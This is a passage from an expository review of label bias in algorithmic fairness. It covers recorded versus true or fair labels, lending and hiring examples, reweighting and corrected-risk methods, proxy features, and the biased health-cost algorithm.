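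Their most direct evidence that parity can harm a disadvantaged group comes from a care programme with room for 2 percent of about 50,000 patients. When they enrolled the patients most likely to incur high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled incurred such costs, and 205 were Black. Requiring equal false negative rates reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients incurred high costs more often, so the model missed a smaller share of their high-cost cases. Equalizing the shares meant requiring a higher predicted risk for Black patients to be enrolled than for other patients.

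Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs, and parity would have enrolled more of them. The result shows that parity does not reliably help a group, but not that it usually hurts one. Cost is also a questionable label because it understates Black patients' needs, as the Obermeyer study found.

Defenders of a common threshold can still reject some of its results. The researchers separate estimating risk from deciding what to do about it. A society might, for example, set a higher threshold for detaining single parents because detaining them does more harm. Darlington's k is a similar preference applied after the prediction, whereas Saravanakumar's correction function builds the preference into the labels. The law may limit thresholds that differ by group.

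### Loans that lower credit scores

The case for using recorded outcomes is strongest when the label is the event the decision maker cares about, such as illness or default. The 2018 version says that failure to repay corresponds "exactly" to the event of interest in lending, which the 2023 version softens to "more closely". Accurate labels also help a model correct for biased features. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, past drug arrests exaggerate Black defendants' risk. A model trained on accurate outcomes and given each defendant's race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants.

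With such labels, ignoring the record can hurt the people it was meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to borrowers after a bank decides. People with credit score x repay with probability ρ(x), whatever their group. Repaying raises a borrower's score by c₊ points and defaulting changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the expected change is

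Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The average change in group j is then

Δμⱼ = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

Here πⱼ(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τⱼ(x) is the share of those people the bank approves. People without a loan keep their score. The bank's profit has the same form, with its own gain from repayment and loss from default. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is the more cautious party, so any loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

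These made-up numbers illustrate the model. Repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns $100 from a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80 percent. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. A larger group has 360 applicants who repay with probability 0.9 and 240 with probability 0.7. The table gives the most profitable policy under each rule, with repayments, defaults and score changes for the disadvantaged group.

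| Rule | Loans to disadvantaged group | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Average score change | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 18 | 2 | +7 | $19,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 32 | 8 | +8 | about $17,500 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 38 | 22 | −3 | $13,000 |

With no constraint, the bank lends to 20 percent of the disadvantaged group and 60 percent of the larger one. Under demographic parity, its most profitable choice is to lend to 60 percent of both. This adds 20 borrowers who each have only a 30 percent chance of repaying and lose 55 points on average. Their losses outweigh the other borrowers' gains. A correction function could relabel these 20 people as good borrowers, but about 14 of them would still default.

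Equal opportunity does better here. The 40 disadvantaged borrowers include 32 of the 50 people in their group who would repay, or 64 percent. To match that rate, the bank cuts its loans to the larger group from 360 to about 350.

The ranking depends on the numbers in the example. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and that in some settings demographic parity helps while equal opportunity harms. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the group's expected score directly, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank could lend to the same 40 people and keep all 360 loans to the larger group, for a profit of $18,000.

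The model assumes that refusing a loan does an applicant no harm, and it covers only one round of lending. If wrong records lead the bank to underestimate the disadvantaged group's scores, the bank lends to too few people in that group, and both fairness rules then help in a wider range of cases.

### Outcomes that outsiders can check

Defenders can also argue that recorded outcomes help outsiders hold a model's developers accountable. To test a model for equalized odds, an auditor needs only each person's group, prediction and outcome. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because companies often keep their models and training data secret. In the COMPAS dispute, the news organisation ProPublica reported higher false positive rates for Black defendants, and the developers replied that positive and negative predictions were right about equally often in both groups. The two sides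 disagreed about which measure mattered, but they calculated their figures from the same predictions and outcomes.

Fair labels provide weaker common ground, because whoever writes the correction function can influence the result. In the extreme case, a developer could define the fair label as whatever its model predicts, and the model would pass every test that compares predictions with labels. If the correction function were published, an auditor could repeat the calculation but still could not check the function against anything that had happened.

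This argument works best when someone other than the decision maker produces the outcome, as borrowers do when they repay a loan. An employer's hiring labels record only its own decisions, so comparing a model with those labels does not hold the employer accountable for the decisions.

Passing the test does not prove fairness either. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for group, outcome and score. The score in the first case uses a stand-in for group, such as the language a person speaks at home, while the score in the second uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and differs between groups. Many people would object only to the first score, but no test based on group, outcome and score can distinguish the two cases. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their measures for finding problems to investigate.

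Researchers who compare methods need a common label too. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error rate any classifier can reach for each permitted gap in true positive rates. These estimates show how far an existing method falls short of the best possible one. The paper takes the given labels as correct and does not argue for that choice.

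### Choosing a better target

The defenders concede that labels can be wrong. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes label bias as "perhaps the most serious obstacle" to fair machine learning, and its remedy is to predict a different outcome. For pretrial decisions, it recommends predicting arrests for violent crime instead of drug offences, because police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offence. The racial mix of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches the mix in victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This match is good evidence against a large overall bias in those arrests, although it cannot show that each label is right.

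In the care programme, the equivalent step is to predict illness instead of cost. Even illness may be the wrong target if the aim is to improve health. The researchers estimated how much the programme would help each patient and found almost no correlation (0.05) with the patient's number of chronic conditions, so the sickest patients were not generally the ones who would benefit most.

The researchers do not think imposing parity can substitute for a better target. In the hiring example, requiring equal error rates would not help, because model A's error rates are already equal when measured against the hiring column. Demographic parity would favour model B, but this is the right choice only because equal shares of men and women are qualified. An employer with only the hiring column cannot check whether those shares are equal, and has no better label to switch to.

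## The view that the record is wrong and the fair label is the true one

An employer without a better label may still have good reason to think its records are wrong. Some researchers start from that suspicion. They hold that the fair label is the true label, such as whether an applicant is qualified, and that the record departs from it. Like Saravanakumar, they would prefer model B in the hiring example, but their reason is that the 20 extra women could do the job.

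### Constructs and observations

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave this view its usual vocabulary. They describe a decision using three "spaces". The construct space holds the characteristics that ought to decide the matter, which nobody can observe directly. The observed space holds measurements of those characteristics, and the decision space holds the outcomes. In their main example, a college wants to admit applicants with potential and regards grit, or perseverance towards a goal, as part of potential. Grit is in the construct space, a grit survey score is in the observed space, and admission is in the decision space.

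Each space has a distance that measures how much two people differ. Friedler and colleagues call a decision rule f fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. For chosen limits ε and ε′, every pair of people x and y must satisfy:

if d_P(x, y) ≤ ε, then d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here d_P is the distance between two people in the construct space and d_O is the distance between their decisions. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule treats people who are far apart in the construct space. It compares applicants by their actual grit, so a college that treats applicants with equal survey scores alike can still be unfair.

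The college cannot measure d_P, so it must make an assumption about it. Under the accurate-record assumption, distances in the observed space differ at most slightly from those in the construct space, so some combination of test scores and school grades ranks applicants by their true ability. Under the equal-groups assumption, which the literature calls "we're all equal", ability has nearly the same distribution in every group. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the construct space is small. The Wasserstein distance is the least that one group's members would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match.

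Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American students. They call it structural bias when measurement distorts the distances between groups more than those within them. A test can exaggerate a real difference, so structural bias does not imply that the groups are equal. But people who suspect bias and don't know its size often assume equality.

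The two assumptions call for different rules. If the record is accurate, the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar measurements similarly. To do this it needs graded decisions, such as a predicted level of performance, because a yes-or-no rule gives opposite answers to nearly identical applicants on either side of the cutoff. If the groups are equal, the college should give every group the same distribution of decisions, whatever the measurements show.

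Each rule fails if the other rule's assumption is true. If the groups really differ in ability, equal distributions disadvantage the more able group. If the measurements exaggerate a difference, a college that relies on them repeats the exaggeration in its decisions.

A college's assumption depends partly on its purpose. It might select for current ability, select for potential at birth, or try to admit each social class at about the same rate. A college that selects for current ability could trust its exam scores, or it could attribute gaps between groups to questions that favour one culture. A college that selects for potential at birth could also make either assumption. But a college that wants similar admission rates across classes has to assume that groups are equal, because it considers the abilities applicants would have had if their backgrounds had been the same. It could make this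 assumption even if its exams measured every applicant's current ability perfectly.

### Matching measures to assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply the same distinction to labels. A university might want to predict which applicants will succeed, but train its model on who graduated within six years. That label misses students who take longer but still succeed, and some groups may have more of them. If Y′ is the true label and Y is the recorded one, the accurate-record assumption is that Y′ = Y, and the equal-groups assumption is that Y′ does not depend on A.

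Yeom and Tschantz object to a model that creates a larger gap between groups than the truth justifies, which they call disparity amplification. With two possible labels, a model amplifies disparity if

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b)|

They then ask which fairness measures rule out amplification without also ruling out a perfect model. If the groups are equal, no difference in selection rates is justified, so demographic parity is the right measure. If the record is accurate, equalized odds is suitable. Suppose both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate u. A group with base rate p then has the selection rate tp + u(1 − p), and the gap between the groups is

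(t − u) × (p_a − p_b)

Since t − u lies between −1 and 1, the gap in selection rates cannot exceed the gap in base rates.

A fairness measure that rests on the wrong assumption does harm. If the groups' true base rates differ by d, demographic parity limits a model's average accuracy across the two groups to 1 − d/2. For the two groups of borrowers, of whom 90 and 80 percent would repay, the limit is 95 percent. If the record is wrong, equalized odds allows amplification. Model A satisfies equalized odds on the hiring column, yet its selection rates differ by 20 points between equally qualified groups.

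Predictive parity does not prevent amplification under either assumption. In the hiring example, a model could select 90 men and 10 women, and the employer had hired 45 of those men and 5 of those women. The model's precision would be 50 percent in both groups. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy even the stricter version, which also covers negative predictions, while selecting nearly everybody in one group and nearly nobody in the other.

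They doubt that either assumption often holds exactly, so they introduce a number α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. A model passes their test if

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| ≤ α × |P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)|

The recorded gap in the hiring example is 20 points. With α at 0, the model must select men and women at equal rates, and with α at 0.5, the rates may differ by up to 10 points. Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting α through social research and public dialogue. But α specifies only the size of the real gap, not whose labels are wrong, so a model that selected the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women would pass the test with α at 0. Yeom and Tschantz recommend using the test to prompt investigation and advise against simply training a model to pass it.

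### Recovering the true labels by reweighting

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the true labels from the recorded ones. They imagine a labeller, such as a manager, who means to be accurate but is biased against a group. Let y_true(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the true label 1, and y_bias(x) the probability that the labeller records a 1. The developer sees only labels drawn from y_bias and cannot learn y_true from them without a further assumption.

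Their assumption has two parts. First, the true labels satisfy a fairness measure that the developer chooses, such as demographic parity. Second, the labeller stays as close to the true labels as the bias allows. Formally, y_bias is the function ŷ that solves this problem:

minimise E[D_KL(ŷ(x) || y_true(x))] subject to E[⟨ŷ(x), c(x)⟩] = ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The function c expresses the fairness measure, the angle brackets denote its average over the two labels, and ε is the amount of bias. For demographic parity, the constraint means that the group's rate of positive labels differs from the overall rate by ε.

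The problem has a known solution, which Jiang and Nachum turn round to express the true labels in terms of the recorded ones:

y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) × exp(λ × c(x, y))

Each protected group has its own λ, which depends on the amount of bias. In the demographic parity case, the formula means that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, so the correction multiplies them by the inverse. Suppose the correcting factor is 7/3 for women and 1 for men. A woman with a recorded 30 percent chance of being hired has odds of 3 to 7, which the correction raises to even odds, or 50 percent. A recorded chance of 10 percent rises to about 21 percent.

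The developer applies the correction by weighting each row in the loss, without changing any label. Jiang and Nachum see this as an advantage because they regard altering labels as training on falsified data. With these factors, every man's row has weight 0.5, while a woman's row has weight 0.7 if the employer hired her and 0.3 if it did not. The 30 hired women have a total weight of 30 × 0.7 = 21, and the 70 rejected women have a total weight of 70 × 0.3 = 21, so the weighted hiring rate for women is 50%, the same as for men.

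The weights on the women's rows now add up to 42 and those on the men's to 50. The main theorem allows for this side effect, because training on the weighted rows is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of people. Jiang and Nachum also prove that with the right λ, a sufficiently flexible model approaches y_true as the data grow. The bound on the error shrinks slowly when there are many features. With ten features, halving it takes about 17 million times as much data.

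Since nobody knows λ, the algorithm searches for it. For demographic parity it works as follows:

1. Set λ to 0 for every group, give all rows equal weight and train a model.
2. Measure how far the model's rate of positive predictions for each group lies above or below the overall rate.
3. Raise λ for a group whose rate is too low and lower it for a group whose rate is too high, in proportion to the gap.
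4. Give the group's positive rows the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative rows the weight 1/(1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain the model with the new weights and return to step 2.

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds of the algorithm with logistic regression, a simple model, on five standard datasets and four fairness measures. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons with ordinary training and two older fairness methods. On the Adult income data, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. But they measured errors against the recorded labels, which they assumed were biased, so these tests cannot show whether the method recovered the true labels.

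The researchers also tested reweighting on data whose true labels were known. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, relabelled a random 20 percent of the training images as "2", and scored the models on the true digits. Ordinary training reached 88.18 percent accuracy, the better of the two older methods 94.05 percent, and reweighting 97.00 percent, close to the 97.85 percent of a model trained on the true labels. However, they had given the method the correct share of 2s, 10 percent, as a target for its predictions, and they had spread the errors at random. An employer does not know what share of women is qualified, and the errors in its records may follow a pattern.

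The method fails in the hiring example because the features reveal which women the employer rejected. The 20 qualified women among them have a recorded chance of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Model A therefore fits the record perfectly under any weights. The version for equal opportunity would never change the weights, because it checks true positive rates on the recorded labels, where model A already passes. Reweighting is suited to correcting for a manager who is somewhat harsher on every woman, but not for one who turns down every woman with a gap in employment.

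### The corrected risk

Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July, models the errors in labels as noise that depends on group. This noise corrupts true labels that come from an ideal, unbiased distribution in the construct space. The paper attributes the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy partly to the category error of treating the observation as if it were the construct. *How to be fair?* (2024) makes the related point mathematically by starting from a fair world in which an accurate model is also a fair one.

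Liou aims to minimise the risk, or expected loss, on the unbiased distribution. Liou derives a corrected risk, which equals the observed risk minus a correction with an exact formula.

Counting errors in the hiring example shows why subtracting something from the observed risk can help. The hiring column wrongly charges a model with an error for each mislabelled woman it selects, and wrongly gives it credit for each one it rejects. Therefore

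true errors = recorded errors − (mislabelled women selected − mislabelled women rejected)

For model B this is 20 − (20 − 0) = 0, and for model A it is 0 − (0 − 20) = 20.

The employer may not need to know which women it mislabelled to estimate how many qualified women a model selects. Suppose it knew that it had rejected 40 percent of the qualified women at random. Each woman it hired would then stand for 1/0.6, or five-thirds, qualified women. If a model selected 50 women, including all 30 whom the employer hired, the employer would estimate that about 30 × 5/3 = 50 of them were qualified. If it had rejected only 20 percent of qualified women, the estimate would be 37.5, so the result depends heavily on an error rate that the employer probably doesn't know.

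Liou handles this uncertainty with a minimax objective. A minimax objective chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the noise processes considered possible. The resulting algorithms need only the biased dataset. On semi-synthetic datasets, which combine real and simulated data, they improved accuracy and fairness over unconstrained training when scored on the unbiased distribution. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar pattern on a dataset with two sets of labels.

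In semi-synthetic tests, researchers know the unbiased distribution because they control part of the data. The result therefore supports the method where labels are wrong in roughly the way *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* assumes, but real employers may make different errors.

Wrong labels are also a problem for people who prefer well-calibrated risk scores to equal error rates. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) shows that if a developer enforces equal calibration across groups on biased labels, the scores will be miscalibrated between groups on the true labels.

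### Facts that someone could have measured better

The idea of a true label fits illness well. A patient with an undiagnosed disease is ill even if the medical record doesn't show it, and a better test could detect it. Similarly, a person either committed a crime or did not, even if the police never find out. Statisticians and epidemiologists call errors in recorded outcomes that differ between groups "differential outcome misclassification", although *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that they have studied it less than other measurement errors. In such cases the true label is also the fair one, and defenders of recorded outcomes can agree, since they too recommend replacing a bad proxy with a better one.

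The true label is harder to establish when the record shows which offenders a judge sent to prison. No test or later event could reveal who should have gone, because that depends on what punishment is for. The "true label" could only be the decision of an unbiased judge, and unbiased judges disagree. Dunkelau and Duong include in the construct space the grade a student should have received without discrimination. That grade is close to a fact for an arithmetic test, but for an essay it depends on what examiners ought to value, so people need a social standard before they can call any label true.

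Jiang and Nachum's results for the Adult data raise the same doubt. Their method produced a model with a 16.5 percent error rate when they assumed that the true labels satisfy demographic parity, and a different model with a 14.5 percent error rate when they assumed equal opportunity. Both models supposedly approximate the true labels. But apart from reporting mistakes, the recorded labels are facts about people's incomes, and men in these data pass the income threshold much more often than women. "True" labels that show no gap must therefore describe something like the incomes people would have in a fairer society, rather than their actual incomes.

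### Facts that are accurate but unjust

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates measurement bias from what it calls "life's bias" by adding a potential space, which holds the abilities people could have developed from birth. The construct space then holds the abilities they did develop. Measurement bias arises between the construct space and the observed space, as when a test underrates someone. Life's bias arises earlier, between potential and developed ability, as when applicants from poor families take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this scheme.

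Friedler and colleagues allow the equal-groups assumption to mean either that the groups are equal or that an institution should treat them as equal because the gap between them has causes outside people's control. They use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the two readings have different practical consequences.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes a bank whose records show women repaying loans less often than men. The bank finds two likely reasons: its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The bank treats both as unjust and corrects for them together.

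Suppose the records show 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women repaying on time, but the gap would have been 6 points if the clerks had applied the same deadlines to everybody. Correcting the measurement removes 4 of the 10 points, so α is 0.6. The other 6 points are real, and if the bank ignores them when it lends, more women will default, which can harm the borrowers themselves, as in the lending model of Liu and colleagues.

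A change to the hiring example shows how the search for true labels can conflict with Saravanakumar's view. Suppose only 30 of the 100 women are qualified, because local girls' schools taught less mathematics, and the employer hired exactly those 30. The record is the same as before but now contains no mistakes, so anyone who wants a model to match the true labels should choose model A. Saravanakumar could still call the record unfair and correct it, but the 20 extra women selected would not yet be able to do the job.

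Someone looking for true labels could point to potential at birth, in which the groups may be equal. But nobody can observe that either, and an employer couldn't use predictions of it to identify who can do the work today. Selecting for potential may be a good policy, but choosing it is a value judgment, like a college's choice of Darlington's k.

Whether real differences caused by injustice should be corrected in the same way as measurement errors depends on why the errors are unfair. Hertweck and colleagues consider an argument from responsibility. If a test's mistakes are unfair because people can't control them, then the effects of poor schooling are unfair too, because people can't control the circumstances they grow up in. An argument from merit supports correcting only the mistakes, because an applicant whom a test underrates already has the ability. Theories of justice also differ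 on which circumstances are unjust. On one view, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in test scores.

They also reject the rule that institutions should equalize selection rates whenever injustice caused a gap between groups with the same potential. In their counterexample, discrimination forces mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop a severe congenital disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines. A perfect test would select more of that group for treatment. Equalizing the rates would leave some children with the disorder or give migraines to some who would have been healthy, and nobody would benefit. Treatment decisions should therefore follow the accurate label in this case,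 even though injustice caused the difference between the groups.

Their other counterexample is the reverse case. After a flood, rescue drones save the most lives if they go to the crowded city, where one group mostly lives. But this leaves people in the suburbs, mostly from another group, with perhaps a tenth of the chance of rescue. No record is wrong, and no injustice led the groups to live apart. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness requires sending some drones to the suburbs, even though fewer people would be saved. They concede that this case is less secure than the first, since anyone who cares only about the number of people rescued will reject it.

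## When training on records reproduces past bias, and when it does not

Saravanakumar assumes that a model trained on biased records will reproduce the bias. This is often true, but ERM can also remove, increase or reverse the bias. The result depends on which features the model has, how the employer uses its scores and how the labels came about.

### What a cut-off does to biased labels

Suppose an employer judges men correctly but turns down a share r of qualified women at random. Let s(x) be the true probability that a woman with features x is qualified. Only qualified women can have the recorded label 1, and each has it with probability 1 − r. With enough data, a model that knows each applicant's sex therefore learns the probability

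P(Y = 1 | x, woman) = (1 − r) × s(x)

ERM with zero-one loss selects a woman when this exceeds one half, which means when

s(x) > 1/(2(1 − r))

If the employer turned down one in five qualified women (r = 0.2), a woman needs a true probability of being qualified above 0.625 to pass, while a man needs only 0.5. The bias now falls entirely on women between 0.5 and 0.625. Women above 0.625 all pass, although the employer turned down a fifth of the qualified women in that group too.

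*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analyses firms that gain u₊ from accepting a qualified person and lose u₋ from accepting an unqualified one. Such a firm's best cut-off is u₋/(u₊ + u₋). If the records mislabel a share r of a group's qualified people as unqualified, the cut-off for that group is divided by 1 − r, so a firm with a high cut-off can end up rejecting the whole group. For example, Hardt and colleagues studied a hypothetical lender that required an 82 percent chance of repayment. If its records hid more than 18 percent of a group's good borrowers, nobody in that group could reach 82 percent. When Liao and Naghizadeh lowered Black borrowers' repayment rates in the same credit data, the most profitable rule excluded Black borrowers entirely, even at relatively low levels of bias.

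Suppose the file in the hiring example contains only sex and qualification. The employer hired 30 of the 50 qualified women, so the model learns that a qualified woman has a 0.6 probability of being hired. Because this is above one half, ERM selects all 50 and removes the bias. If the employer had hired only 20 of them, the probability would be 0.4 and ERM would select none, leaving qualified women worse off than under the employer, who would have hired 40 percent of them.

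A cut-off of one half cannot remove the bias if places are limited and the employer ranks applicants by score. Qualified men score 1 and qualified women score 0.6 or 0.4, so the women rank below every qualified man in both versions. With 50 places, the employer would hire no women, and with 60 places it would hire ten.

Some fairness constraints can undo this kind of bias. When the errors are random, the women the employer hired are a representative sample of the qualified women. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that, in this case, a model with equal true positive rates on the record also has equal true positive rates on the true labels. The same does not hold for false positive rates, because the recorded negatives include qualified women. If the errors depend on the features, as they do for model A, equal true positive rates on the record do not guarantee equal true positive rates on the true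 labels.

### Deleting the protected attribute

The model in these calculations used each applicant's sex as a feature. If the employer removes it, leaving qualification as the only feature, the model must give every qualified applicant the same score. That score is 0.8 if the employer hired 30 of the qualified women and 0.7 if it hired 20. In both cases, ERM selects all the qualified applicants, and a ranking by score cannot place the qualified women below the qualified men.

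Deleting sex from the records stops working once another feature acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the employer hired 20 of the 50 qualified women, chosen at random, and the records also show gaps in employment. Forty of the qualified women and five of the qualified men have such a gap, but the gaps did not affect the employer's decisions.

| Qualified applicants | Women hired | Men hired | Share hired | ERM's decision |
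|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap (40 women, 5 men) | 16 | 5 | 47% | Reject all 45 |
| Without a gap (10 women, 45 men) | 4 | 45 | 89% | Select all 55 |

The model now rejects 40 qualified women and five qualified men because of a feature that has nothing to do with qualification. In general, if a share w of the qualified people with features x are women, the model learns

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(qualified | x) × (1 − r × w)

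As the features separate women from men better, w gets closer to 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model gets closer to a model that has each person's sex as an input.

A model can infer sex from written applications even when sex is not one of its features. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* used 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's. They left sex out of the features and used a language model to turn the documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. Given the embeddings of a random man and a random woman, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6 percent of the time, and 81.2 percent of the time after the researchers masked names, pronouns and other signs of sex. When the changes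 to the scores averaged 2.5 points, the model trained on them placed almost no women in the top fifth of applicants.

The same experiment shows that biased predictions don't prove the labels were biased. Even a model trained on the original scores rated the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version. A model with more information about past academic performance had almost no such bias. The embeddings had probably missed something relevant that was correlated with sex, so the model used sex as a substitute. The researchers suggest that a similar omission could explain why an Amazon hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring records.

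### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets to measure the effect of label bias on models. They changed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered labels. The table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs. The second column shows how well the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

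| Dataset and groups | Group predictable from features | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, men and women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest images, men and women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Folktables employment, white and other | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
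| COMPAS, white and Black | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

On the Adult data, flipping a fifth of the labels more than doubled the gap. On Folktables and COMPAS, where the features are much less predictive of group membership, even flipping every positive label made no statistically significant difference. Label bias also had less effect on the gap when the researchers removed, one at a time, the features most correlated with group membership.

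Biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. On Folktables, the model could not distinguish the mislabeled group from the other, so it predicted fewer positives for both, and the true positive rate fell in both. On the chest images, it could distinguish them, so the advantaged group's rate stayed fairly stable while the other group's fell.

The original labels may already contain bias, particularly in COMPAS, so the experiment measures only the effect of the bias the researchers added. They also flipped labels at random, and the bias of real decision makers may not be random.

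Missing people mattered less than wrong labels. Removing the whole disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap little in most datasets. This is expected because removing rows at random leaves the share of positives among similar people unchanged, whereas flipping labels lowers it. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than training on those labels in six of eight comparisons, but only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation.

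Losing only positive cases is an intermediate problem. If a share d of a group's positives is missing from the records, a case whose true probability of being positive is s gets a learned probability of (1 − d)s/(1 − ds). A cut-off of one half on the learned probability then corresponds to a true probability of 1/(2 − d). For d = 0.2 this is 0.556, compared with 0.625 when the same share is present but mislabelled as negative.

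Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of loss in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. In their data, the people whom the best possible classifier accepts have a 60 percent chance of a positive label, so by the formula its decisions would stay the same until a third of the group's positives had been deleted. With 3,000 training examples and no more than 20 percent of the positives deleted, an ordinary model agreed with the best classifier more often than a model constrained to satisfy equalized odds did. The ordinary model agreed with the best classifier less often as more positives were deleted.

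### Health costs as a label for need

Unlike those experiments, in which researchers created the bias, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* studied a biased label that hospitals were already using. The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

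The researchers had each patient's score, diagnoses, laboratory results and costs, so they could compare the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The developers deliberately left race out of the algorithm, as Inverse reported, but this did not prevent the gap.

The patients' averages show that cost was a poor label for need. Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Even a model that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would underestimate Black patients' need. In the hiring example a cut-off removed the bias, but no cut-off could do so here because the programme chose its patients by rank.

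The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by 86 percent according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and by 84 percent according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Either figure is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias. The true gap in health may have been larger than the researchers measured, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

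### When more features make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make a model worse when the model is trained on some proxy labels. Developers usually assume this can't happen, since a model can ignore what it doesn't need.

Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth in the second's, so we would estimate about four past offences for the first person and ten for the second. Suppose also that each person's future level of offending is halfway between their past level and a common average of seven.

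| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.75 | 1.7 |

If a model trained on arrests uses neighbourhood as a feature, it will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be rearrested. But that person is less likely to offend, so adding neighbourhood moves the prediction in the wrong direction as a measure of offending. A model that used only past arrests would rate the two people equally, which is closer to the truth.

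Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result for predictions scored by squared error. Let G be the amount by which the extra features reduce the unexplained variance of the proxy. Let C be the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same basic features. Adding the features then changes the error on the true outcome by

G − 2C

G is never negative, so the extra features help only if C is more than half of G. If the proxy is the true outcome plus independent noise, C equals G and the extra features never hurt. In the neighbourhood example, C is negative, so the extra feature must do harm.

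Nobody can calculate C without the true labels, so a developer has to make an assumption. The researchers tested several assumptions on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county by simulating who would reoffend. Adding the neighbourhood as an input made predictions of reoffending worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

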